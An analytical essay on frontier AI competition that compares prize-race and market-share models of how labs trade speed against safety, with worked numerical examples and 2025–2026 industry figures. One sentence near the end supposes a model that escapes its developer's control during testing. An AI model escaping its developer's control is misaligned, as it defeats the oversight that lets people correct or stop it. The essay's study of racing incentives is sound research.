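# Frontier AI competition as a contest for market share rather than a race to one prize

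## Prizes, market shares and the firms that compete in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A small number of companies, called frontier labs, train these models and compete for the people and businesses that use them. Theorists often describe this competition as a prize race, in which the first lab to reach some threshold of capability takes the whole reward. But in most markets the second-best seller earns something too, so the competition can also be described as a market-share contest. In this kind of contest, every lab gets a share of the reward, and its share grows with its performance relative to the others.

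Suppose a lab releases the best model in the world in March and a rival releases a better one in May. The first lab may have won something permanent that the rival's release cannot take away, or it may have won two months of extra customers, some of whom leave in May.

Frontier AI companies often overtake one another. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days later. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability index, scores the two models at 153.4 and 153.8, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Companies lose the lead somewhat more slowly than this suggests, because Epoch counts any increase in the top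 score as a change of leader, even when both models come from the same company. For instance, GPT-5.4 Pro led for seven weeks in the spring of 2026 until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Pro.

People who expect a permanent prize usually assume that a lab with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, until no rival can catch up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do the cognitive work people do. The labs' own plans give some support to the idea of a self-reinforcing lead. Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1* (2026), in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. On the blogger thezvi's reading, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and it expects to lose to its rivals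 if that fails.

The same prospectus also contains some evidence for the two-months answer. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so last year's best model evidently brings in little revenue now. But the figure includes revenue from customers who moved from an old Claude model to a new one as well as from customers who came from a competitor, so it is evidence of how long models last but little evidence of how long customers stay.

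Whether labs compete for market share or for one permanent prize affects how much care they take before release. As an invented example, suppose customers spend $5 billion a month on AI models, and a lab gets 30% of that when it is level with its rivals and 40% when it is ahead. Being ahead for two months then brings it an extra $1 billion in revenue. If arriving first in March instead won it the whole market permanently, it would gain an extra $3.5 billion every month. Now suppose the lab learns in March that two more months of testing would remove a small risk of a serious accident but lose it the lead. In the market-share case, waiting costs $1 billion, which a cautious board might well accept. If the whole market is permanently at stake, almost any risk short of the lab's own ruin starts to look worth taking.

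Real labs face something like this choice. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, TechCentral.ie reports, that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't take them. When its shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe, in a message that appears in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. How much Anthropic would lose by keeping that promise depends on how much a few months in the lead are worth.

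### The labs and what they sell

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which has roughly a billion weekly users. It sells subscriptions, business products and access to its models through an API, which lets customers connect their own software to a model and pay by use. Since February 2026 it has also sold advertising, shown to users of the free version and the Go subscription, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. OpenAI told investors that only about 8.5% of weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

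Anthropic, which makes Claude, earns most of its revenue by charging customers for the text they send and receive, measured in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, makes Gemini. Google sells it by subscription and through an API, and builds it into existing products such as its search engine. xAI, which makes Grok, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, first made its Llama models "open-weight", meaning that it published their trained parameters so that any company could run them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains that this made sense because Meta earns its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its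 income, and because, as a latecomer with a weaker model, it had no other way to matter in the market. Meta's newer Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available through an API instead. Several Chinese labs, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish the weights of many of their strongest models.

The order of these companies changes. In November 2024, the top four in Korinek and Vipra's table were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, in that order. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. The older ranking is based on users' votes between pairs of answers and the newer one on benchmark scores, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the difference in method alone is unlikely to explain Meta's rise from outside the top four.

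A lab's stake in the competition depends partly on what it sells. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, divides demand for AI into businesses, consumers, governments and companies' own internal use, such as improving ad targeting. A company that uses AI internally can profit from a good model without selling it. Anthropic, by contrast, gets substantially all of its revenue from its AI tools, so losing ten points of market share would hurt it much more than it would hurt Google.

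### A few terms, with everyday examples

Training is the main fixed cost of an AI model, because it costs the same however many people use the model. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* put it at hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model in 2024, with relatively low running costs afterwards. The marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more request, is not zero, since every answer uses computing time. Labs also commit years ahead to renting chips and data centres, so part of the cost of serving customers stays fixed even when customers use less. Anthropic warns investors that slower growth than it expects could strain its finances for this reason, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

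A product has network effects when each user gains from others using it or building on it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to its first user and gets better with every friend who joins. Network effects are weaker for AI models than for social media, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking article. A chatbot answers a tax question equally well whether or not the user's friends have accounts.

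A switching cost is the expense or trouble of changing suppliers. Someone who moves to a new bank has to redirect a salary and a dozen regular payments, and will probably forget one. A business that changes its AI supplier may have to rewrite the instructions it gives the model and test its software again. Many people use competing suppliers in the same period instead of choosing one, which is called multi-homing. A household that subscribes to two streaming services is multi-homing, and so is a programmer who sends difficult work to one lab's model and routine work to a cheaper one.

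External harm is damage that falls on people other than the seller and its customers and that the seller does not pay for. When a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, the owner and guests are content, but the neighbours lose sleep. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are like those neighbours, because they never bought anything from the lab. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic includes weapons development and cyberattacks among the possible misuses of its models and says that people could sue it over harm. If a court makes the lab pay for some of the harm, that part is no longer external, but the victims still bear the rest.

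### Winner-take-all, winner-take-most and an even split

Take three labs in a market where customers spend $100 billion a year. Lab A has a slightly better model than Lab B, and Lab B a slightly better one than Lab C. The revenue could fall out in very different ways, in billions of dollars:

| Type of market | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Gain to B from changing places with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
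| Winner-take-most | 60 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| Winner-take-all | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The models are equally good in all three rows, but the reward for getting ahead, shown in the last column, changes. That reward is what tempts a lab to hurry.

In a winner-take-most market, the leader earns most of the revenue or profit while its rivals survive. Profit can be much more concentrated than revenue. If each lab in the middle row has fixed costs of $12 billion a year, then ignoring marginal costs, Lab A makes a profit of $48 billion, Lab B $13 billion and Lab C $3 billion. Lab A has 60% of the revenue but 75% of the profit. If fixed costs rise to $16 billion, Lab C loses money and eventually leaves the market.

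The table does not show how long a winner keeps its lead. Lab A could take the whole market in March and lose it all to Lab B in May. The market would be winner-take-all in both months, but neither lab would have won a permanent prize. Economists do not always separate how much a winner gets from how long it keeps it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe a winner-takes-all outcome as an extreme form of first-mover advantage, which combines how much the leader gets with how much of that comes from having been early. It seems better to measure these separately in a market with a new leader every couple of months.

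### Three quantities

Share sensitivity is how strongly a firm's market share responds to a small lead in quality, speed or price. Formulas for contests write it as *r*. An old comparison from Korinek and Vipra shows why it is a separate matter from quality itself. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model stood 37 points above Google's on a leaderboard where people judge pairs of answers, and the leaderboard turns a gap of Δ points into a chance of winning one comparison:

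P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

For Δ = 37 this gives 55.3%. If every customer tried both models once and bought the one that gave the better answer, OpenAI would get about 55% of these sales. If every customer instead bought whichever model topped the leaderboard, OpenAI would get all of them. The quality gap is the same in both cases, but share sensitivity is low in the first and as high as it can be in the second.

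Lead persistence is how much of the market share won by being early remains once rivals have caught up. Choi and his co-authors call it first-mover advantage, and in their model the firm that deploys early keeps a larger share than a competitor that enters later. Persistence is harder to identify in real cases. Korinek and Vipra noted that by November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still had a clear lead in users and revenue. Persistence may explain some of that lead, but OpenAI had kept improving its models and still ranked first, so some customers may have been buying the best product. OpenAI later lost its revenue lead, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above OpenAI's.

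The remaining quantity is the share of any harm that the lab itself bears, through liability or through lost customers and a damaged reputation. In the model by Choi and colleagues, an unsafe system can do great damage to society, but the firm bears only part of it.

The invented lab from the beginning illustrates how the three combine. Its share sensitivity is the ten points of market share that a lead brings, worth $1 billion over two months. If half of those points stay with the lab for a year after its rival overtakes it in May, that persistence adds $3 billion, making a March release worth $4 billion. If skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $300 billion of damage, the expected loss is $3 billion. A lab that bears a tenth of the harm counts this as $0.3 billion and releases in March whether or not the share persists. A lab that bears half counts it as $1.5 billion,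 so it releases in March if the share persists and waits if it doesn't. With the size of the market fixed, the lab's gain comes entirely from its rivals' revenue, whereas the expected $3 billion of damage is a net loss.

High switching costs raise lead persistence but lower share sensitivity. They discourage the leader's customers from leaving, but they discourage rivals' customers too, so a small lead attracts few of them. Software that picks a model afresh for every request has the opposite effect, because a slightly better model wins a lot of work at once and loses it when a rival improves. But people choosing their first AI supplier have nothing to switch from, so in a young market a small lead may still win many of them, and switching costs then help to keep them.

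## The prize race: how it is modelled and what it assumes

Economists modelled prize races for decades before anyone applied the models to AI. Their usual case was a patent race, in which several companies look for the same invention. The first to find it gets the exclusive right to sell it, and the others get nothing for the money they spent.

### The patent race

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms each decide at the start how much to spend on research, *x*. The money buys a rate of discovery, *h(x)*, rather than a discovery on a fixed date. A firm with a rate of 0.2 a year takes five years on average, though it could get lucky in the first month. The first firm to make the discovery wins a prize worth *V*, so each firm expects a profit of

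V·h(x) / (h(x) + a + ρ) − x

Here *a* is the sum of the rivals' rates of discovery, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money for each year it has to wait. Without *ρ*, the fraction h(x)/(h(x) + a) would simply be the firm's chance of winning, which is a half for one of two equally fast firms. Including *ρ* makes the prize worth less because it arrives later. The firm subtracts all of *x* because it pays for its research whether it wins or loses. (Loury's own *V* is a yearly income, which has to be divided by the discount rate to give the value of the whole prize used here.)

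Suppose two firms compete for a prize of $100 billion, each with a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, and the discount rate is 10% a year. Each expects 100 × 0.2/0.5 = $40 billion before costs. If one raises its rate to 0.3, its expected winnings rise to 100 × 0.3/0.6 = $50 billion, while its rival's fall to $33.3 billion. The faster firm would pay up to $10 billion for the extra speed. But the two firms together gain only $3.3 billion, because the discovery is expected sooner, and the other $6.7 billion comes from the rival.

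This is why Loury's firms spend more on research than would be best for them jointly. Too many firms also enter the race, since a newcomer ignores how much its entry reduces the others' expected gains. But this reasoning includes only the prize's value to the firms. If the invention is a new antibiotic worth far more to patients than to its maker, the extra speed may still be good for society.

Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, although the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, got the opposite result on spending by changing how the firms pay. Loury's firms spend their whole research budget at the start, while Lee and Wilde's pay a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost that stops as soon as anyone wins. If two firms each have a discovery rate of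 0.2 per year and running costs of $4 billion a year, the race lasts 2.5 years on average and costs each of them about $10 billion in running costs. A third identical firm shortens the race to about 1.7 years and reduces each firm's running costs to about $6.7 billion. It also makes waiting less attractive, because a firm that fails to win this year is less likely to get another chance, so each firm spends more per year.

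AI labs pay for research in both ways, since they pay salaries month by month but commit to chips and data centres years ahead. So these two papers don't settle whether another competitor would make each lab spend more or less.

### Racing to the Precipice

In a patent race, the only thing that can go wrong is losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility of a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be very powerful. Each team has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. This AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the risk, because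 those teams never finish.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, it gets *1 − e*, where *e* is the "enmity", or how much a team loses when another wins. A rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's choice depends only on enmity and on its lead in capability over the second team, Δ:

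leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the second team overtake it. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to close the capability gap *Δ* by cutting its own safety to just below *s − Δ*, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s − Δ*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *(1 − e)s*. Staying behind is at least as good when *s* is no more than *Δ/e*, so the leader chooses *s = Δ/e*.

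Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, its safety is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, its safety is 0.5 and the probability of disaster falls to 50%. The lead is the same in both cases, but in the second case the second team gets a payoff of 0.6 when the leader succeeds, so it is less willing to risk disaster to overtake. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

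The model by Armstrong and colleagues already includes cases in which the losers keep a business. A payoff of 0.6 for coming second is far from winner-take-all. If the payoffs are money and the winner's business is worth $100 billion, the runner-up's is worth $60 billion. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the advantage of being first is "not especially strong".

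Enmity covers more than money, though, so we can't work out the enmity between two labs from their market shares alone. A team that goes bankrupt may still be glad to be alive and to use its rival's AI, which lowers its enmity. Another team may keep most of its customers but believe that its rival will misuse the technology, which raises its enmity.

Bova and colleagues use the model to study a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose enmity is 1, every firm pledges half of the prize, and the firms regard donations to the chosen causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. The pledge works because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. A market that leaves the runner-up with plenty of customers also narrows the gap, and it doesn't depend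 on firms keeping a pledge.

The number of teams and what they know about each other also matter. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the full-information formula gives these average probabilities of disaster:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 67% | 35% |
| Five teams | 83% | 60% |

Extra teams raise the risk because the two most capable teams tend to be closer together. If capabilities vary more, leads are larger and the risk is lower. The risk is higher when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows any team's capability, even its own, compared with 67% if both know both capabilities. Frontier labs are probably nearer to full information, since anyone can test a rival's released model, although they may not know what the rival is about to release.

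The 80% and 67% figures are not forecasts, because the model measures a lead in units of how much a team must give up to be completely safe, and nobody knows how many benchmark points a real lab would have to give up. But the model does suggest that near-ties are dangerous. When two labs are almost level, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in December 2025, the leader in the model takes few precautions unless enmity is also very low.

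Low enmity can also represent a market only up to a point, because the highest score always wins, however small the lead. A slight improvement therefore either changes who wins or does nothing, whereas in a real market it might move 2% of customers. Capturing that effect requires a model in which firms are paid by market share.

### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, adds a limit on resources to the race model. Each firm has a limited number of chips and researchers, and those it uses to go faster are not available to make its system safer. An earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), described the rules. As in the patent race, firms finish at random times. The probability of catastrophe depends on how much the first firm to reach AGI put into speed relative to safety. If there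 is a catastrophe, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner takes a prize.

Adding firms to this race has two opposing effects. Each firm has less influence on who wins and a smaller share of the industry's resources, which weakens its incentive to race. But each firm also has less reason to be careful, because its own recklessness only matters if it reaches AGI first. That happens half the time for one of two equal firms, and a tenth of the time for one of ten. Overall, in this model, splitting the same resources among more firms speeds up the industry and makes AGI more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

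They also find a critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it if there are fewer firms than this and a negative one if there are more, but the firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

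Suppose the prize is $100 billion, a catastrophe is as bad for each firm as losing $200 billion, and AGI has a 40% chance of causing one whoever builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −$20 billion, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival win has an expected payoff of −$80 billion, which is $60 billion worse than winning.

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of this comparison because it is the same in both cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar cancellation in its own model of the race to AGI. The loss would not cancel completely if the firm were more careful than its rival, because winning would then also make a catastrophe less likely.

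Now suppose the loser of a safe race keeps a business worth $60 billion. Losing is then worth 0.6 × 60 − 80 = −$44 billion, and winning is only $24 billion better. The danger is the same as before, but the firm has much less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

The model may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds in the Harris School article that their calls for regulation could be partly self-interested, because common rules would reduce the pressure on each firm to keep pace with the others. This seems plausible, although a lab that expected rules to hurt its rivals more than itself would also ask for them.

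The model's policy results depend on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can put resources into safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

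Consolidation helps because it pools resources that would otherwise be split among firms. Dziuda suggests combining it with support, so that each of the remaining firms has enough resources for both safety and progress. The drawback is that customers usually benefit from competition. Two other policies keep the private firms separate. If one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A government project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private competitors while offering a safer route to AGI.

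A government would need to know the critical size before it could use these results. That size depends on the value of the prize and the danger of racing for it, and people disagree greatly about both. I therefore trust the mechanism more than any particular number of firms.

### What the models assume

Five assumptions could fail in a market where several labs sell AI models at once. Not every prize-race model makes all of them.

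| Assumption | Loury; Lee and Wilde | Armstrong and colleagues | Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A finish line | Yes, the invention | Yes, the first AI | Yes, AGI |
| Lasting victory | Yes, the income never ends | In effect, since the game ends there | In effect, since the game ends there |
| Nothing for losers | Yes | Only if enmity is 1 | Yes, if there is no catastrophe |
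| Risk only from the winner | No disaster in the model | Yes | Yes |

The model depends heavily on having a finish line, before which nobody earns anything and after which the competition is over. Real labs sell models throughout, so a lab that never reaches AGI may still earn a great deal. Labs also disagree about what would count as AGI. An achievement can look like a finish line and turn out not to be one, as when 16 labs passed the original GPT-4 within two years. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition without a finish line. Its firms choose when to stop advancing and continue to earn from what they have already built.

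The prize race also assumes that the winner's advantage lasts, which could be true even without a clear finish line. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes this assumption openly and in its strongest form. The first to achieve AGI gains decisive military, geopolitical and economic dominance over the second, whereas the first mover in an ordinary patent race "simply gains a market share advantage". That understates the stakes of a patent race, since in Loury's model the winner collects the income forever and the losers get nothing. The larger difference is that a company that loses a patent race has wasted its research budget, while a country that loses the race the paper describes has lost its independence.

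It matters who is racing because, as Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita note, countries have an extra reason to go fast, which is to stop a rival from winning. We could infer little about how two hostile governments would behave from evidence that AI companies share a market peacefully.

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't require losers to get nothing, and the race it describes becomes safer as losers get more. If the second-best lab has a healthy business, that is a reason to use a lower enmity in the model rather than an objection to it.

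The assumption that only the winner creates risk seems the least realistic for today's labs, because several have models in use at the same time and criminals can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. If the assumption were true, a careful leader would protect everyone, however careless the other labs were.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, every player has a product to compete with, and the least restrained player determines the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one makes nobody safer and only weakens its own product, so it relaxes its restrictions until it is only as careful as that player. In equilibrium all players are equally careful, and how careful they can be depends entirely on the preferences of the most reckless player.

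Polborn also finds that two competitors can be worse than many, at least when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, because a small relaxation by one player is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. In the AGI race model he wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, by contrast, more firms mean more danger. Merging five labs into two would make AGI safer in that model but could make it more dangerous in Polborn's model, where a single developer would be safer than either two or five.

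## Contests in which firms are paid by share

Economists often model competition for market share with a formula that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. If lab *i* spends *xᵢ* on making its product better, faster or cheaper, then

share of lab i = xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x_N^r)

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is share sensitivity. If one of two labs outspends the other by 10%, it gets 51.2% of the market when *r* is 0.5, 52.4% when *r* is 1 and 59.4% when *r* is 4. When *r* is infinite, any lead wins the whole market, as in the prize race.

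### How much the labs spend

If customers spend *V* in total, lab *i* makes a profit of *V* times its share, minus *xᵢ*. It keeps raising its spending until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of revenue. Writing *S* for the sum of the rivals' *xⱼ^r*, that happens when

V · r · xᵢ^(r−1) · S / (xᵢ^r + S)² = 1

Identical labs all spend the same amount, *x*, so *S* is (N−1)x^r. The condition then shrinks to r(N−1)V/(N²x) = 1, which gives

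x = r(N−1)V / N²

If a market is worth $100 billion and *r* is 1, two labs each spend $25 billion to earn $50 billion. If *r* is 0.5, each spends $12.5 billion and earns the same $50 billion. With *r* at 1, adding a third lab reduces each lab's spending to $22.2 billion but raises the industry's total spending from $50 billion to $66.7 billion.

Identical labs always end up with equal shares, so their spending doesn't change how the market is divided. If two such labs both halved their spending, both would be richer. Their customers might be worse off, because some of that money pays for better models. The formula also takes the size of the market as given.

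The equilibrium exists only if each lab's revenue covers its spending, since a lab can always choose to spend nothing. This requires *r* to be at most N/(N−1), which is 2 for two labs and 1.5 for three. If *r* were 1.8, three labs would each spend $40 billion to earn $33.3 billion. One would do better to stay out, and the other two could then each spend $45 billion and make a small profit. When *r* is above 2, even two labs have no settled level of spending, because whatever they spend, one of them would gain by changing its amount. Theorists then assume the labs choose their spending at random, so rivals can't anticipate it.

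### A share of the market or a chance at all of it

The same formula can describe a lottery in which a lab gets a 40% chance of the whole market instead of 40% of the market. A risk-neutral lab, which cares only about its average profit, values the two equally. An extra dollar of spending also raises the value of both by the same amount, so two labs with an *r* of 1 spend $25 billion each in either case. A lower *r* would reduce their spending, but dividing the prize does not by itself.

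Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested this in a laboratory. Two players competed for 100 experimental francs, and each chose an effort *e* at a cost of e²/100. To get a player's performance, the experimenters multiplied the effort by a random number, between 0.5 and 1.5 in the version with less noise. That version has these equilibria:

| Contest | *r* | Who gets the prize | Predicted effort | Predicted profit |
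|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer wins | Infinite | One player | 70.7 | 0 |
| Lottery | 1 | One player | 34.6 | 38 |
| Shared prize | 1 | Both players | 34.6 | 38 |

Effort falls by half between the top two rows, although one player takes the whole prize in both. Sharing the prize makes no further difference to effort. When the best performer wins, the two players together are expected to spend as much on effort as the prize is worth. More noise lowers this effort because it makes a small lead less likely to win. With random numbers between 0 and 2, predicted effort in that contest falls to 50.

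Real players also put in the most effort when the best performer won. But they put more effort into lotteries than into shared prizes, although the theory predicts no difference between the two, and they typically overspent in both. Cason and colleagues also measured how much each person enjoyed winning for its own sake, and those who enjoyed it more tried harder. So sharing a prize may make people compete somewhat less hard. Some board members of AI companies probably enjoy winning too, but it is harder to say whether sharing would have the same effect on them.

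Labs have less reason to spend when part of their revenue is fixed than when all of it depends on performance. Suppose two labs each have $40 billion of revenue from customers who will never leave, and compete only for the remaining $20 billion. With an *r* of 1, each spends $5 billion, compared with $25 billion if the whole $100 billion were contested. In the laboratory experiments of *Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests*, one grand prize drew more effort than several smaller ones, and equal prizes drew less effort than unequal ones. The incentive to spend depends on how much revenue a lab can win or lose by its own efforts, and that amount can be small or large in a market with several healthy firms.

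The share and the lottery are not equivalent for a risk-averse firm, which would rather have $50 billion for certain than toss a coin for $100 billion. In a lottery, spending more also increases what a firm loses if it doesn't win, which tends to discourage spending. In the 2020 experiment, more risk-averse players put in less effort, and sharing the prize weakened that effect. A certain share could therefore give a risk-averse firm a stronger reason to spend than a gamble of the same average value.

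The danger of bankruptcy can instead make labs spend more. Suppose the loser of the lottery goes bankrupt, which costs its owners another $40 billion. Winning is then $140 billion better than losing, and each of two labs spends $35 billion rather than $25 billion. Borrowed money can have a similar effect. If a losing lab leaves its lenders unpaid, it counts the cost of its spending only if it wins, and here it spends $33.3 billion. If the same two labs divide the market, both can pay their debts and each goes back to spending $25 billion. But a lab that needs 20% of the market to pay for the data centres it has already rented will compete very hard to avoid falling from 21% to 19%.

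### Adding safety

None of this includes safety yet. As an invented example, suppose that each of two labs puts a fraction *x* of its resources into speed and the remaining 1 − x into safety. Speed determines market share through the Tullock formula. With probability 1 − x the lab keeps its revenue, and otherwise an accident costs it all of that revenue. If its rival puts *y* into speed, the lab expects to earn

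V · (1 − x) · x^r / (x^r + y^r)

When both labs choose the same speed x, a small increase in one lab's speed raises its share at a proportional rate of r/(2x) and lowers its chance of keeping the revenue at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − x). The lab stops increasing its speed when the two rates are equal, which gives x = r/(2 + r).

| *r* | Resources put into speed, *x* | Chance of keeping revenue | Expected revenue per lab in a $100 billion market |
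|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 80% | $40 billion |
| 1 | 0.33 | 67% | $33 billion |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | $25 billion |
| 4 | 0.67 | 33% | $17 billion |

The accident rates are unrealistically high because the example gives the labs no milder way to go fast, but the direction of the effect seems right. Both labs become more reckless as customers become more responsive, though each has half of the market in every row. Both would earn more if they both slowed down.

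The formula for *x* doesn't include the harm an accident does to other people. With an *r* of 1, the labs put a third of their resources into speed whether an accident would cost the public $1 million or $1 trillion. If a lab had to pay $50 billion in damages after an accident, *x* would fall from 0.33 to 0.20. But fixed damages reduce *x* less as the market grows. If the market then grew to $400 billion and the damages stayed the same, *x* would rise to 0.29, because there would be more revenue to compete for.

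The value of *x* also depends on where customers go after an accident. In the table, a lab gains nothing when its rival fails. If the rival's customers moved to the surviving lab instead, *x* would be 0.24 rather than 0.33 when *r* is 1, because a lab that stayed in business might gain the whole market.

### When small leads matter less

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of a paper published in 2024, let small leads matter less in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Each of two teams still has a performance *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety. But the team with the higher performance no longer wins for certain. Team 1 wins with probability

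e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. This has the same shape as the leaderboard formula for comparing two models' answers. A lead of 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time if *m* is 1 and 64.6% of the time if *m* is 6. The original race is the case of infinite *m*. Decisiveness plays much the same role as *r*, except that it works on the difference between two performances rather than their ratio.

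Risk generally rises with decisiveness (*m*) and disappears as *m* approaches 0. When *m* is low, a weaker team wins more often, and weaker teams cut more corners. But cutting corners also gains a team less, so teams do less of it, and this effect usually outweighs the first. If every team knows the others' capabilities, however, simulated risk rises sharply at first and then falls slightly once *m* is above about 20.

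Decisiveness also changes whether it is dangerous for labs to know how capable their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that it often is. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability, because teams that learn they are far apart can relax. This modestly favors public benchmarks if customers don't all switch to the top-ranked AI system. But nobody has measured *m* for real labs in the model's units, so we don't know whether it is above or below 6.

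### More labs, more accidents

Paying firms by share also keeps more competitors in the market. Suppose three labs compete with an *r* of 1, and one has to pay 50% more than the others for the same improvement. In equilibrium, that lab still takes 14% of the market and makes a small profit. If the best performer won the whole market and luck played no part, the higher-cost lab would not compete at all.

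In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) had 93 students add up two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. Of these, 69 could choose between earning 40 cents for each correct answer and competing for $20 against the recorded scores of three earlier students. More of them entered the contest when the $20 was divided in proportion to correct answers than when the best scorer took it all, and the total number of correct answers was also higher. The difference came from weaker students, who were less discouraged by a strong opponent when the prize was shared. The stronger students performed about equally well under both rules.

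Extra entrants are a clear gain for someone who wants more sums done, but with a dangerous technology they also add risk. If three labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. In a race where only the winner's system can do harm, the chance would be 2%. To match that, each of the three labs would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.7%.

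The 5.9% figure assumes that accidents at the three labs are independent. If all three use the same flawed training method, their accidents may tend to happen together, which would make a year with at least one accident less likely. The risk may also depend on how much people use the models rather than on the number of labs. Three labs with a million users each might then cause no more accidents than one lab with three million. This seems more plausible for bad medical advice than for a model that escapes its developer's control during testing.

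Extra labs can also make each lab less careful. In the invented example of speed and safety with an *r* of 1, adding a third lab raises *x* from 0.33 to 0.40, because each lab has a smaller business to lose and more customers to win from rivals.

Emery and colleagues found a further problem when the losers' precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each team then gets only part of the benefit of its own safety work and can rely on the efforts of others, as countries can with carbon emissions. Suppose enmity is 0.9, nobody knows anyone's capability, and the winner's and loser's precautions count equally. By the paper's formula, teams choose 45% less safety than they would if only the winner's precautions counted, unless they were already taking every precaution. When teams know their capabilities, the losers also tend to take fewer precautions than the winner.

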